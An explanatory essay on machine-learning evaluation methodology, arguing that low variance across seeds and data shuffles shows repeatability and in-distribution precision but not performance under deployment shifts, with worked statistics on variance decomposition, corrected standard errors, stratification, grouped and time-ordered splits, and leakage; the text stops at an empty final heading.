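# Whether low variance across seeds and data shuffles shows that a model will generalise to deployment conditions

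## What is claimed when results barely change between runs

A developer usually trains a machine-learning model on one part of a dataset and scores its predictions on the rest, called the test set. The scores depend partly on chance, for instance on which rows end up in the test set, so careful evaluators repeat the procedure several times and compare the scores. Many published papers take small differences as a sign that the model generalises, meaning that it performs well beyond the examples it learned from. Papers often then assume, without argument, that the model will also perform well in deployment, which is a separate claim.

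*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared eight methods of predicting when a computer-controlled machine tool will fail. Each of the 10,000 rows of synthetic data gives the machine's type and five readings such as torque, rotational speed and tool wear. About 3.3% of the rows are failures. The researchers set the costs at $25,000 for a missed failure, $5,000 for a failure caught in time and $500 for a false alarm, then scored each method by how much it saved compared with waiting for machines to break. The best method, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), saved 70.8%.

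The researchers ran every method five times. Each time they shuffled the dataset, trained on 80% of it and tested on the remaining 2,000 rows, which included 66 failures. They explain that they repeated the runs because "consistent performance across seeds demonstrates robust generalization." Their results tables give averages over the five runs but no measure of how much the runs differed, so a reader cannot check how consistent the performance was. They do report that the ranking of the methods stayed stable across all five splits.

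### Seeds, splits and spread

A computer produces "random" choices from a formula that needs a starting number, called the seed. The same seed gives the same choices every time. Dhande and colleagues used the seeds 42 to 46, which have no special significance. Changing the seed changes the order of the rows after a shuffle. It can also change the training, for example by changing the starting weights of a neural network or the rows used to train each tree in a random forest. A run is one complete training and evaluation with a given seed and data split.

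When one class is rare, a plain shuffle may leave too few examples of it in the test set. Stratification prevents this by splitting the failures and the healthy rows separately, so that both parts keep the 3.3% share of failures. Every test set in the maintenance study therefore has 66 failures, whereas without stratification the count would typically differ from 66 by about seven. Holding the count fixed makes scores vary less between runs. *Cross-validation*, a page in the user guide of the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that stratification "can artificially shrink the spread" of scores.

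Many evaluators use cross-validation instead of separate shuffles. They divide the dataset into equal parts, called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. In repeated stratified cross-validation, they keep the class proportions the same in every fold and repeat the whole procedure with new folds. Five independent 80-20 shuffles cover the data less evenly because about a third of the rows (0.8 to the fifth power) appear in none of the test sets.

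The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of scores minus one, and taking the square root. In *A hybrid machine learning approach for automated malaria diagnosis*, Siddiqui, Bera and colleagues (2026) tested an image classifier on 15,938 blood-cell images from one Indian research institute, using five folds, and obtained accuracies of 98.2, 98.6, 98.4, 96.8 and 98.7%. The mean of these scores is 98.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. They report a standard deviation of 0.2 and conclude that the low value "confirms the robustness and generalization ability" of the method.

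Data are independent and identically distributed when every row comes from the same process and does not depend on earlier rows. According to the scikit-learn guide, this "rarely holds in practice", and it does not hold for the maintenance data. The documentation for the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020) states that air temperature follows a random walk, in which each value starts from the last, and that each job adds a few minutes of wear to the tool in use. Neighbouring rows are therefore alike. Dhande and colleagues refer to 10,000 machines, but the documentation refers to 10,000 data points, and the accumulating wear looks more like one process over time than thousands of separate machines. Shuffling places similar neighbouring rows on both sides of the split, which is one route to leakage, a link between training and test data that will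 not exist in use.

### Three questions behind the word "generalisation"

Somebody who reruns an experiment may only want to know whether the result is repeatable. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) quotes the Association for Computing Machinery's definition of repeatability, which requires the same team, using the same setup, to obtain the same measurement to a stated precision. For machine learning, *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether a run repeats exactly under fixed conditions from how much results vary across runs. Researchers can fix the seed to help a run repeat exactly, or change it to measure the variation.

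Some researchers rightly claim only that their results do not depend on a lucky seed. *A graph neural network surrogate model for mesh-based crashworthiness prediction* (2025) studies how vehicle panels deform in a crash. It reports that the network's error varied little across four training seeds compared with the gaps between competing models, and concludes that the gains were "not driven by a single favourable seed". Four seeds are few, but they are the right kind of evidence for that claim.

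In-distribution performance is how well the training procedure does on new cases from the same population, such as more rows generated by the same process or more patients of the kind who already attend the same hospital. Medical statisticians call this reproducibility, a word computer scientists use for repeating an experiment. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, follow the medical usage and credit it to earlier work by Justice and colleagues. They also separate the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a learning algorithm. This distinction matters for repeated runs because five runs produce five models, and their average score describes the training procedure rather than the particular model that is deployed.

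The factory's manager wants to know how well that model will perform under the conditions of its use, with other machines, at another site, next year. Alpers and Westphal call this transferability, and machine-learning researchers call it out-of-distribution generalisation. Assessing it requires testing the model on data from elsewhere, which medical researchers call external validation. This practice is far from routine. In an automated keyword search, Alpers and Westphal found that 604 of 4,354 publications on clinical prediction models in 2025, or 13.9%, described an attempt at external validation in the abstract. Van Calster and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that researchers should assess a model across many locations and over time, and that one favourable result does not justify calling it "externally valid".

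A similar ambiguity arises in evaluating language models. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The broader figure is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. It is still an in-distribution measure because it covers only similar questions, so it does not show how the model copes with users who ask for something else.

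### How conditions of use can differ from the data

A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model learned from and the one it meets in use. Researchers sort shifts by which part of the data changes. Write X for the inputs (here the sensor readings) and Y for the label (failure or no failure). The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

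Here P(Y|X) is the probability of failure given the readings, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of readings among failing machines, or among healthy ones. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the definitions below. The maintenance examples are hypothetical, but they start from the temperature range and failure threshold in the synthetic dataset's documentation.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from machine maintenance |
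|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A workshop runs at 310 K, though training temperatures clustered around 300 K; the same combinations of readings still lead to failure. |
| Label shift (class shares) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Failures rise from 3.3% to 8% of cases, while failing and healthy machines each give the same readings as before. |
| Concept drift (relation of input to label) | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | A cheaper tool fails once wear times torque passes 9,000 minute-newton-metres, where the old one lasted to 11,000. |

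In real data, several kinds of shift usually occur together. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, studied semiconductor production data in a project with Samsung Electronics, where a model estimates wafer quality from sensor signals. Over the months, representative sensor readings and the values to be predicted both drifted upward. The researchers attribute such changes to ageing equipment, which acts gradually, and to process adjustments, maintenance and drifting sensor calibration, which can act abruptly. Randomly shuffling several months of such data before splitting it would put early and late wafers in both the training and test sets, so the drift would barely show up as a difference between them. Choi and colleagues kept the wafers in time order instead.

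Concept drift is the hardest case. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels, because the learning procedure has no access to those changes. With the cheaper tool in the table, a model that had learned the old threshold perfectly would miss every overstrain failure between 9,000 and 11,000, and training it on more data from the old tools would only reinforce that threshold.

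### The inference as an argument

Someone who reads a small spread as a promise about use is relying on something like this:

1. Several runs, with different seeds and different splits of one dataset, gave nearly the same score.
2. When runs agree in this way, their average is close to what the procedure would achieve on new cases from the population behind the dataset.
3. The machines, sites and periods in which people will use the model resemble that population.
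4. Therefore the model will do about as well in use as it did in the tests.

The agreement between runs is an observation. Inferring from it that the model will perform similarly on new cases of the same kind is a statistical step, and how well that inference holds depends on factors such as whether the rows are independent and the number of failures in each test set, which is 66. The claim that the dataset resembles deployment conditions is about the world outside the dataset, so repeated runs do not test it.

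Suppose one factory matches the synthetic dataset in every respect and another has bought the cheaper tools. Dhande and colleagues' five runs would produce the same scores whichever factory the model was deployed in, because the scores depend on the dataset, the code and the seeds, and the choice of factory changes none of these. More seeds would not help, because every shuffle reorders the same rows, with the same temperatures and failure thresholds. Models from different runs can agree on the test rows and still behave differently on other data, which researchers call underspecification. Even if the models agreed on all data, they could all be wrong about the cheaper tools.

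Classification researchers take for granted that future cases come from the same distribution as the data used to build the model. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand suspects that this assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". He cites Hoadley's remark that the test sample is supposed to represent the future population but is usually a random sample of the current one. How often the assumption fails is an empirical question, and Hand does not give a count.

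Some papers present cross-validation results as evidence about real-world performance. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation on the same synthetic machine-tool dataset and presents the result as "real-world validation". *Two-Stage Hierarchical Pruning (THP-CNN) of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which identifies bacteria from images of their colonies, treats a narrower confidence interval over folds as a reason for more confidence in "real-world scenarios". *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* limits its claim to what varied, saying that small deviations indicate consistent generalisation "for various partitions of the data set".

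Dhande and colleagues say they are worried about a lucky or unlucky split, and varying the split is a sensible response. They also list among their limitations that other machine types, environments and operating conditions require "additional validation". Elsewhere, though, they rely more heavily on in-distribution results. They accept a gap of up to five percentage points between training and test savings because, they say, plant operators budget for that much degradation when they deploy models across production lines. But the training and test data come from one dataset, so the gap cannot measure degradation across production lines. They also present the 3.17-point gap of their causal model, which encodes the physical mechanisms of failure, as consistent with the idea that causal relationships hold up when the data vary. Yet two non-causal methods, random forest and AdaBoost, had smaller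 gaps of 2.44 and 1.82 points.

They make a related mistake about instability. They write that good performance on one seed and poor performance on others indicates instability and overfitting, which is reasonable as a warning sign. They then add "conversely" and draw the favourable conclusion from consistent results. But a procedure can fail in use for reasons unrelated to instability, as in the factory with the cheaper tools, so consistent results don't rule out those other causes of failure.

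An engineer may still have good grounds for believing that deployment resembles the dataset. For example, the new production line may have the same machines, sensors and jobs as the old one, and the model may run for a month before someone retrains it. Repeated runs are then useful evidence about performance in use, but the evidence that deployment resembles the dataset comes from knowledge of the factory or from a test on data that represent it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* sets the same requirement for medicine: a validation study has little value unless it represents the population and setting in which doctors will use the model.

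## Working out what the repeated runs measure

Repetition can make agreement between runs much better evidence of performance on new cases of the same kind, but how much better depends on what the evaluator repeats. Retraining a network with ten seeds on one fixed split measures something different from redrawing the split ten times, though an evaluator may report either as a mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

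### What each kind of repetition changes

| Repetition | What changes between runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New seed, same split | Starting weights, order of the training rows, random subsets inside a random forest | The training rows and the test rows |
| New stratified split | Which rows train the model and which test it, plus everything in the row above if the training seed changes too | The dataset, the sizes of the two parts, the number of failures in each |
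| Repeated stratified cross-validation | The division into folds, and with it the training and test rows; each row serves as test data once per repeat | The dataset, the fold sizes and (to within a row) the number of failures per fold |

In all three cases the rows come from one dataset, so no repetition brings in a machine, site or month that the dataset lacks.

One seed often controls several of these choices, as in the maintenance study, where it set both the shuffle and the training. The spread then mixes their effects. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021) is a widely cited attempt to separate them. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) cites it when it names data splitting as the largest source of variation, ahead of row order, starting weights and the search for good settings. An evaluator who changes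 only the training seed therefore usually leaves out the largest source.

Researchers agree less about the smaller sources of variance. Jordan (2024) reviews the earlier work in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the order of the data mattered more than the starting weights, two other groups found the reverse, and a fourth found that changing a single bit of one starting weight produced the full disagreement between networks. This hardly matters to an evaluator, because one new seed can change all these sources together.

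### Evaluation noise and training instability

Call the trained model g, and write R(g) for its true error, the average error it would make on an unlimited supply of new cases from the population behind the dataset. Nobody can observe R(g). The evaluator observes M(g), the error on a finite test set. Eve and colleagues divide the variance of the measured error into two terms:

Var[M(g)] = E[Var(M(g) | g)] + Var[R(g)]

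This is the law of total variance. When a quantity is divided into groups, its total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. Here each group consists of one trained model and all the test sets it could have been evaluated on. If the test rows are independent of the training rows, the model's average error over those test sets is its true error, R(g), which is why R(g) appears in the second term.

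The first term is evaluation noise, the error from using a finite test set. The second is training instability, the real differences in quality between models trained with the same procedure.

Evaluation noise is easy to estimate when each prediction is either right or wrong. If a model with error rate R is tested on n independent rows, the variance of its measured error rate is R(1 − R)/n. For a model that is right 98% of the time, tested on 2,000 rows, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. The noise is larger when the evaluator measures the share of failures the model catches, because only the rows with failures count. If the test set has 66 failures and the true share is 90%, the standard deviation is 3.7 points, so a single test could easily give 84% or 96% for the same model.

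The noise has two parts of its own. Let d = M(g) − R(g) be the amount by which a test misjudges one model. Then

Var[d] = Var(E[d | split]) + E[Var(d | split)]

The first part is shared by every model that the procedure could train on a given split. If the test set happens to contain many borderline cases, all of the models will look worse than they are. The second part is specific to one fit: two networks trained on the same rows with different seeds get different borderline cases wrong. Averaging K fits on one split leaves a variance of

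shared part + (fit-specific part)/K

so no number of extra seeds reduces the shared part. Training instability divides in the same way, into a part that comes from the random choices in training and a part that comes from which rows the model learned from. The next table collects the effects of averaging over many runs.

| Source of variation | New seeds, same split | New splits and new seeds |
|---|---|---|
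| Noise shared by all fits on a split | Unchanged | Falls, to a floor set by the dataset |
| Noise specific to one fit | Divides by the number of runs | Divides by the number of runs |
| Instability from random choices in training | Divides by the number of runs | Divides by the number of runs |
| Instability from the choice of training rows | Unchanged | Falls, to a floor set by the dataset |
| Difference between the dataset and conditions of use | Unchanged | Unchanged |

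Eve and colleagues measured the difference between the two columns on simulated data. They fitted each method 20 times, either on one frozen split with 20 seeds or on 20 fresh splits, and repeated this on 1,000 simulated datasets with 100 training rows each. For the same amount of computation, fresh splits reduced the standard deviation of the averaged test error (after subtracting each model's true error) by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every method. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, gained nothing from 20 repeats on the frozen split because all 20 fits were identical. Its spread across seeds is zero, which means only that its training has no random steps.

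Fit-specific noise made up 65% of the evaluation noise for a regression on 50 randomly chosen features and 55% for a small neural network, but only 1% for a method that averages 200 randomised decision trees. The tree method averages out most of its randomness within a single fit, so an evaluator learns very little from changing its seed. Random forests work similarly, and their scores often barely change when only the seed is different.

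#### How much of a seed spread is real

The spread across seeds can also exaggerate the differences between models. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, using 60,000 seeds for each of four training lengths. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some pairs of seeds differed by more than a point.

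To find out whether the lucky networks were really better, Jordan scored each one on two halves of the test set. The best quarter of networks on the first half were on average only 0.02 points better than the mean on the second. Jordan also derived an estimate of the true variance between runs:

true variance ≈ Var[M(g)] − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and the sum is what the variance would be if the networks' errors on different images were unrelated. (The exact version multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which is almost 1.) The true standard deviation was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed one. After only four passes through the data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one was 0.52, so nearly all of the spread was real. An evaluator who stores every run's prediction on every test row can do the same calculation,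 though the estimate will be rough with five runs instead of 60,000.

Jordan's figures also give a rough estimate of the shared noise. For one network with 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the total evaluation noise has a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. The fit-specific part has a standard deviation of about 0.145 points, and subtracting variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 points for the part that all networks share. The mean of 60,000 runs has almost no error from seeds, but as an estimate of accuracy on new photographs of the same kind it is still uncertain by about 0.18 points, which the spread between runs does not measure.

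In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. In a longer training setup with 500 seeds, the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off, and Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan's result suggests that the remaining spread could instead be noise from the finite test set, which persists however long training lasts. Picard did not score the lucky seeds on a second set of images, so the real differences between those networks are unknown. Under either explanation, a developer who tries many seeds and reports the best score will overstate how good the model is.

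Jordan names two exceptions to the finding that true variance is small: unstable training, as when developers adapt some large language models to a new task, and test data from a different distribution than the training data. In both cases, different seeds produced models that truly differed in quality.

### Why more splits stop adding precision

Suppose the evaluator draws K splits and averages the K scores. Each score has variance s², and each pair of scores has covariance c, a measure of how far they move together from one dataset to another. The variance of the average contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, all divided by K²:

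Var = s²/K + (K − 1)c/K

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) derived this formula for repeated random splits in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. As K grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches c. The variance of the average levels off because all the splits reuse the same rows. If the dataset contains unusually easy cases, every split includes some of them, and only new data can correct that.

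The spread between splits does not reflect this common error, because anything that moves all the scores together cancels when each score is compared with their mean. On average, the squared standard deviation calculated from the K scores equals s² − c. The spread can therefore be small either because the scores vary little from dataset to dataset (small s²) or because they vary a lot but move together (c almost as large as s²). In the second case, the average is a poor estimate despite the small spread.

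Nadeau and Bengio estimated c by assuming that a row's error does not depend on which training set produced the model. Two random test sets, each containing a fraction t of the data, share on average a fraction t of their rows, which gives c ≈ t·s². With 20% test sets, five splits reduce the variance to 0.36s², and more splits cannot reduce it below 0.2s².

The same assumption gives a correction to the usual standard error. The naive formula divides the observed standard deviation S by √K, as if the runs were independent. The true variance is about s²(t + (1 − t)/K), while S² estimates s²(1 − t). Dividing one by the other gives

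corrected standard error = S × √(1/K + n_test/n_train)

Suppose ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, which make 100 runs, give scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. The naive standard error is 0.02/√100 = 0.002. Each test fold is one ninth the size of its training set, so the corrected standard error is 0.02 × √(0.01 + 0.111), or about 0.007. For an average accuracy of 0.900, the 95% interval is about 0.896 to 0.904 by the naive formula and 0.886 to 0.914 by the corrected one. With the naive formula, an evaluator can make the reported uncertainty as small as they like by adding repeats. Going to 100 repeats would cut the naive standard error to 0.0006, whereas the corrected one would only fall to about 0.0067.

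The correction is smaller with few runs, but the standard deviation is harder to estimate. The five malaria accuracies in the previous section have a standard deviation of 0.77 points, which gives a naive standard error of 0.35 and a corrected one of 0.52. After allowing for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, the corrected 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the mean. Even if the five scores were independent and normally distributed, they would be compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.2 points, so a small standard deviation from five runs is weak evidence that the true one is small.

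The correction can also make a seemingly significant difference between two methods non-significant. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example of 50 runs in which one method beats another by 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.040 in the differences. The naive standard error is 0.0057, which makes the difference look highly significant (p = 0.00006). The corrected standard error is 0.0145, which raises p to 0.09, a value most researchers would not count as significant. The guide adds that the corrected test does not by itself establish "clinical usefulness, transportability, or freedom from leakage".

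The correction still relies on a guess about c. It is a further approximation for repeated cross-validation, because its derivation assumes independent random splits and the folds within one repeat never overlap. No formula can remove the guesswork entirely. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator calculated from one run of cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of data.

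The reason is that the variance of the cross-validation average depends on three quantities: the variance of one row's error, the covariance of two rows' errors in the same fold, and the covariance of two rows' errors in different folds. A positive covariance between folds makes all the errors rise or fall together, and in a single dataset a shared rise looks exactly like a slightly worse method. The evaluator would need several independent datasets to tell the two apart. The theorem does allow estimators, such as the Nadeau-Bengio correction, that are roughly right under further assumptions.

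### What the cross-validation average estimates

An average over runs describes the training procedure rather than the final model, which a developer usually trains on all the data after cross-validation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) show in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* that a developer can learn little about that model from the average.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same size better than it estimates the final model's own error. Their strongest result is that, across datasets with the same input values but different random noise in the outcomes, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's own error. If the noise happened to produce an unusually bad model, cross-validation on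 the same data would not reveal it. A developer would learn just as much about the final model's error by cross-validating on a colleague's dataset with the same inputs and fresh outcomes.

This matters most when there are many inputs relative to the number of rows. With few inputs and many rows, all the models the procedure might return are nearly the same, and the gap between the two errors is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. This is probably true of the maintenance data, with 10,000 rows and a handful of readings, at least for simple models. In simulations of logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the final model's error, so the two are not exactly independent outside the linear case.

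#### Intervals that are too narrow

Evaluators often calculate a confidence interval from the errors on individual rows, treating them as independent. Bates and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 90 rows and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. A 90% interval should miss the true error in 10% of repetitions, but these intervals missed it in 31%. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

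The cause is again the covariance between errors, which arises because every row serves for both training and testing. Bates and colleagues object that earlier corrections, including Nadeau and Bengio's, do not measure this covariance. Their own remedy, nested cross-validation, measures how far cross-validation misses on parts of the dataset where the evaluator can check it:

1. Divide the data into folds and set one fold aside.
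2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimated error.
3. Train a model on all of those remaining folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two errors, then subtract the part that comes from the limited size of the fold set aside (the variance of its row errors divided by its number of rows).
5. Do this for every fold, repeat with many fresh divisions, and average the results.

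The average estimates the squared error of cross-validation. After small adjustments for sample size and bias, its square root replaces the naive standard error. In a similar simulation with 90 rows, ordinary intervals missed the true value in 28% of cases and nested ones in 13%, though the nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. With 200 rows, the miss rates were 21% and 8%. The advantage shrinks with more data. In a plain linear regression with 20 inputs, the ordinary intervals became acceptable at about 400 rows.

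Nested cross-validation is expensive. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, calculate that five folds with the recommended 200 repeats require 3,000 model fits, and by the same formula ten folds require 11,000. For ridge regression and some related methods they give a formula that needs only one fit. Anyone training large neural networks has no such shortcut and will probably have to rely on the Nadeau-Bengio correction or a large separate test set. (Many researchers use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, in which an inner loop chooses a model's settings and an outer loop scores the result. That procedure does not produce these intervals.)

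All of these methods assume that the rows are independent draws from one population. The nested version checks cross-validation against a fold from the same dataset, so its wider intervals account for having too few rows but not for differences at a new factory.

### How much repetition helps

Within that population, repeated splitting reduces evaluation noise more than the Nadeau-Bengio approximation implies. Eve and colleagues measure the reduction by the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of K splits.

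Measuring this requires knowing each model's true error, so they simulated data or took large public datasets, drew small samples from them to play the part of an ordinary study, and used a large remaining portion to score each model almost exactly. In the simulations, with 1,000 training rows and 20% of the data for testing, 200 splits gave these gains:

| Method | Sample gain after 200 splits |
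|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.8 |
| Average of 200 randomised trees | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 10 |
| Regression on random features | 15 |

The first two figures are close to the ceiling of 5 that follows from Nadeau and Bengio's assumption when a fifth of the data is held out for testing. Ridge regression makes nearly the same errors whichever rows it trains on, so testing a row a second time adds almost no information. The neural network makes different errors each time it is trained, so each further split adds some information. On real data (Yelp reviews and images of lymph-node tissue), gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. Repeated five-fold cross-validation did about as well as independent shuffles.

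A large gain from averaging over splits shows that a single split would have given a noisy score, and that the noise differed enough between splits to average out. It doesn't show that the method is good. A method with a low gain may be making the same mistakes on every split.

Eve and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop adding splits. After three splits, the evaluator takes each pair and calculates how strongly the two models' errors correlate on the rows that both splits tested. Averaging these correlations and multiplying by the test fraction gives what they call redundancy, which requires no extra training to calculate. High redundancy means that further splits will mostly repeat what the evaluator already knows. Across 663 simulated configurations, those with higher redundancy tended to have smaller eventual gains (rank correlation −0.81).

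Repetition can also uncover failures that a single split would miss. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 Yelp reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most individual splits, but its training occasionally failed and its score collapsed, so BERT had the slightly higher mean. A single split put BERT ahead in only 24% of 50 repetitions, and extra test data did not help. Averaging over 20 splits raised this to 56%, which still left the ranking by mean score wrong nearly half the time.

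A handful of runs can easily miss such failures. In another of their experiments, where a random search chose the settings of a small neural network, 51 of 20,000 fits had a test error more than ten times the median. Five runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including even one of these fits. The five scores would nearly always have agreed well, yet about one deployed model in 400 would have been useless. More repetition is the right answer here, because the problem lies in the training procedure and an evaluator who does enough runs will see it.

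Many fields still do too little repeated splitting. Eve and colleagues cite a survey by Kolasa and colleagues of 10,963 healthcare studies that used machine learning, of which fewer than 14% reported cross-validation. Eve and colleagues recommend splitting the data repeatedly, which is good advice when using a small dataset to estimate performance on similar cases.

### What stratification does to the spread

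They also recommend stratifying every classification split, and their experiments show when this matters. The tissue images fell into two equally common classes. For three networks that had learned the task reasonably well, stratification left the variance about the same, because their errors did not fall mainly on one class. A fourth network had learned almost nothing and often gave nearly the same prediction for every image, so its score depended largely on how many images of each class were in the test set. For this network, stratification halved the variance of accuracy and cut the variance of a stricter measure, which penalises confident mistakes, by a factor of 48.

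The useless network thus gained the most stability. The reduction in variance is legitimate if the question concerns a population with the same class shares, since random variation in those shares is then only a nuisance. But the evaluator has fixed the shares by design, and they may well differ in deployment.

Consider a model that catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 95% of healthy rows (its specificity). A manager will want to know its precision, the share of alarms that are real:

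precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of rows that are failures. The table applies the formula to 2,000 rows, with the model itself unchanged throughout.

| Prevalence | Failures | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 3.3% | 66 | 59 | 97 | 38% |
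| 8% | 160 | 144 | 92 | 61% |

Failures make up 3.3% of every stratified test set from the maintenance data, so precision will be near 38% in each run. At a factory where only 1% of cases are failures, precision would be 15%, meaning that 85% of the alarms would be false. Shuffling without stratification would not have revealed this drop. Each test set would usually contain between 52 and 80 failures, giving this model a precision between about 32% and 43%, which is a wider spread but still far above 15%.

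How much this matters depends on the score. With the costs from the maintenance study, the same model would save 69% at a prevalence of 3.3% and 62% at 1%. This drop is much smaller because missed failures cost so much more than false alarms.

An evaluator can adjust for a change in prevalence without new data by reporting sensitivity and specificity and recalculating precision for the prevalence the factory expects. This recalculation is valid only under label shift. If failing or healthy machines also give different readings, sensitivity and specificity will probably change too, and the evaluator will need test data from the new conditions to measure the change.

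## Choosing what the test split holds out

Most datasets cover several patients, machines, hospitals or months, so an evaluator can test a model on unfamiliar ones by keeping a few out of training. An ordinary shuffle puts examples from every machine and month in both the training and test sets. Switching between these two kinds of split can change a score by nearly forty points, and the split that gives the misleading score may also have the lowest variance across runs.

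### Naming the unit that will be new

Before splitting the data, an evaluator should write down what the deployment data will contain that the training data will not. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) work through three medical uses in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. A diagnostic tool is used on new people, so all of one person's records must stay on the same side of the split. A tool that predicts how a known patient will fare next month can train on that patient's earlier records, but the test should use later ones. If a second clinic will adopt the tool, the test data should come from a clinic that contributed no training data.

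Units are often nested. For example, a vibration recording comes from a bearing in a machine in a factory. If the evaluator holds out only recordings, the training and test data will share bearings, and if they hold out bearings, the two sets will still share machines. The evaluator should therefore split at the highest level that will be new in use. If the model will be used in a new factory next year, the test data should come from a different factory and a later period than the training data.

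| Split | What the test set contains | Claim it can support | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rows drawn from the whole dataset | Further rows from the same patients, machines and months (or new patients, if each contributed one row) | New units of any larger kind |
| Grouped | All data from some patients or machine parts | New patients or parts at the same sites | New sites, later periods |
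| Leave-one-site-out | All data from one site, with each site taking its turn | A new site that resembles those in the dataset | Sites unlike them, later periods |
| Time-ordered | Everything after a cut-off date | The next period, for the same machines or patients | New machines or patients, changes that begin later |
| Spatial | All data from one area | Places about as far from the training data as the test area is | More distant or very different places |

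An evaluator can repeat a time-ordered split by moving the cut-off forward and training each time on everything before it. Choi and colleagues' semiconductor data drift, so they should be split this way. The synthetic maintenance data could also be split by time, with the first 8,000 rows for training and the last 2,000 for testing. A sudden drop in recorded wear should mark a new cutting tool, so an evaluator could also keep all of one tool's jobs in either the training set or the test set. Neither split would show whether the model generalises to a second factory.

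Records may not identify the unit that should be held out. Factories often label vibration data by sensor and keep no record of which bearing was fitted at the time. Holding out whole sensors is a reasonable substitute, but a sensor can pick up vibrations from a neighbouring bearing, so holding out groups of nearby sensors or entire machines is safer.

### How leakage gets into a test

Leakage usually inflates test scores. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) trace it to how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They gathered 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields. The reviews all reported leakage, and together they found errors in 329 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan treat that total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

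Some leaks come from preparing the data before splitting it. Suppose an evaluator copies each rare failure until it appears ten times, to balance the classes, and then randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training. If one copy lands in the test set, the probability that the other nine do too is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Practically every failure in the test set therefore also appears in the training set. Other leaks come from inputs that reveal the answer, such as using a patient's blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure.

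In the remaining leaks, the test set does not match the claim. Researchers may train on data from after the test period, test on people who also appear in the training data, or test in one region and make claims about others. Kapoor and Narayanan add that links between training and test data are not a problem if the claim is about a population with the same links. Putting records from the same patient in both sets can therefore be appropriate if the model will be used on patients it was trained on, but not if it will be used on new ones.

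Repeating the runs does not expose leakage, because each run repeats the leak. Reading the paper may not expose it either. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers from leading political science journals that reported complex models beating logistic regression at predicting civil war. They found that all of the claimed advantages came from leakage, and that the complex models did not do substantively better once the errors were corrected. None of the errors could be found just by reading the papers.

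### The same models on four kinds of test data

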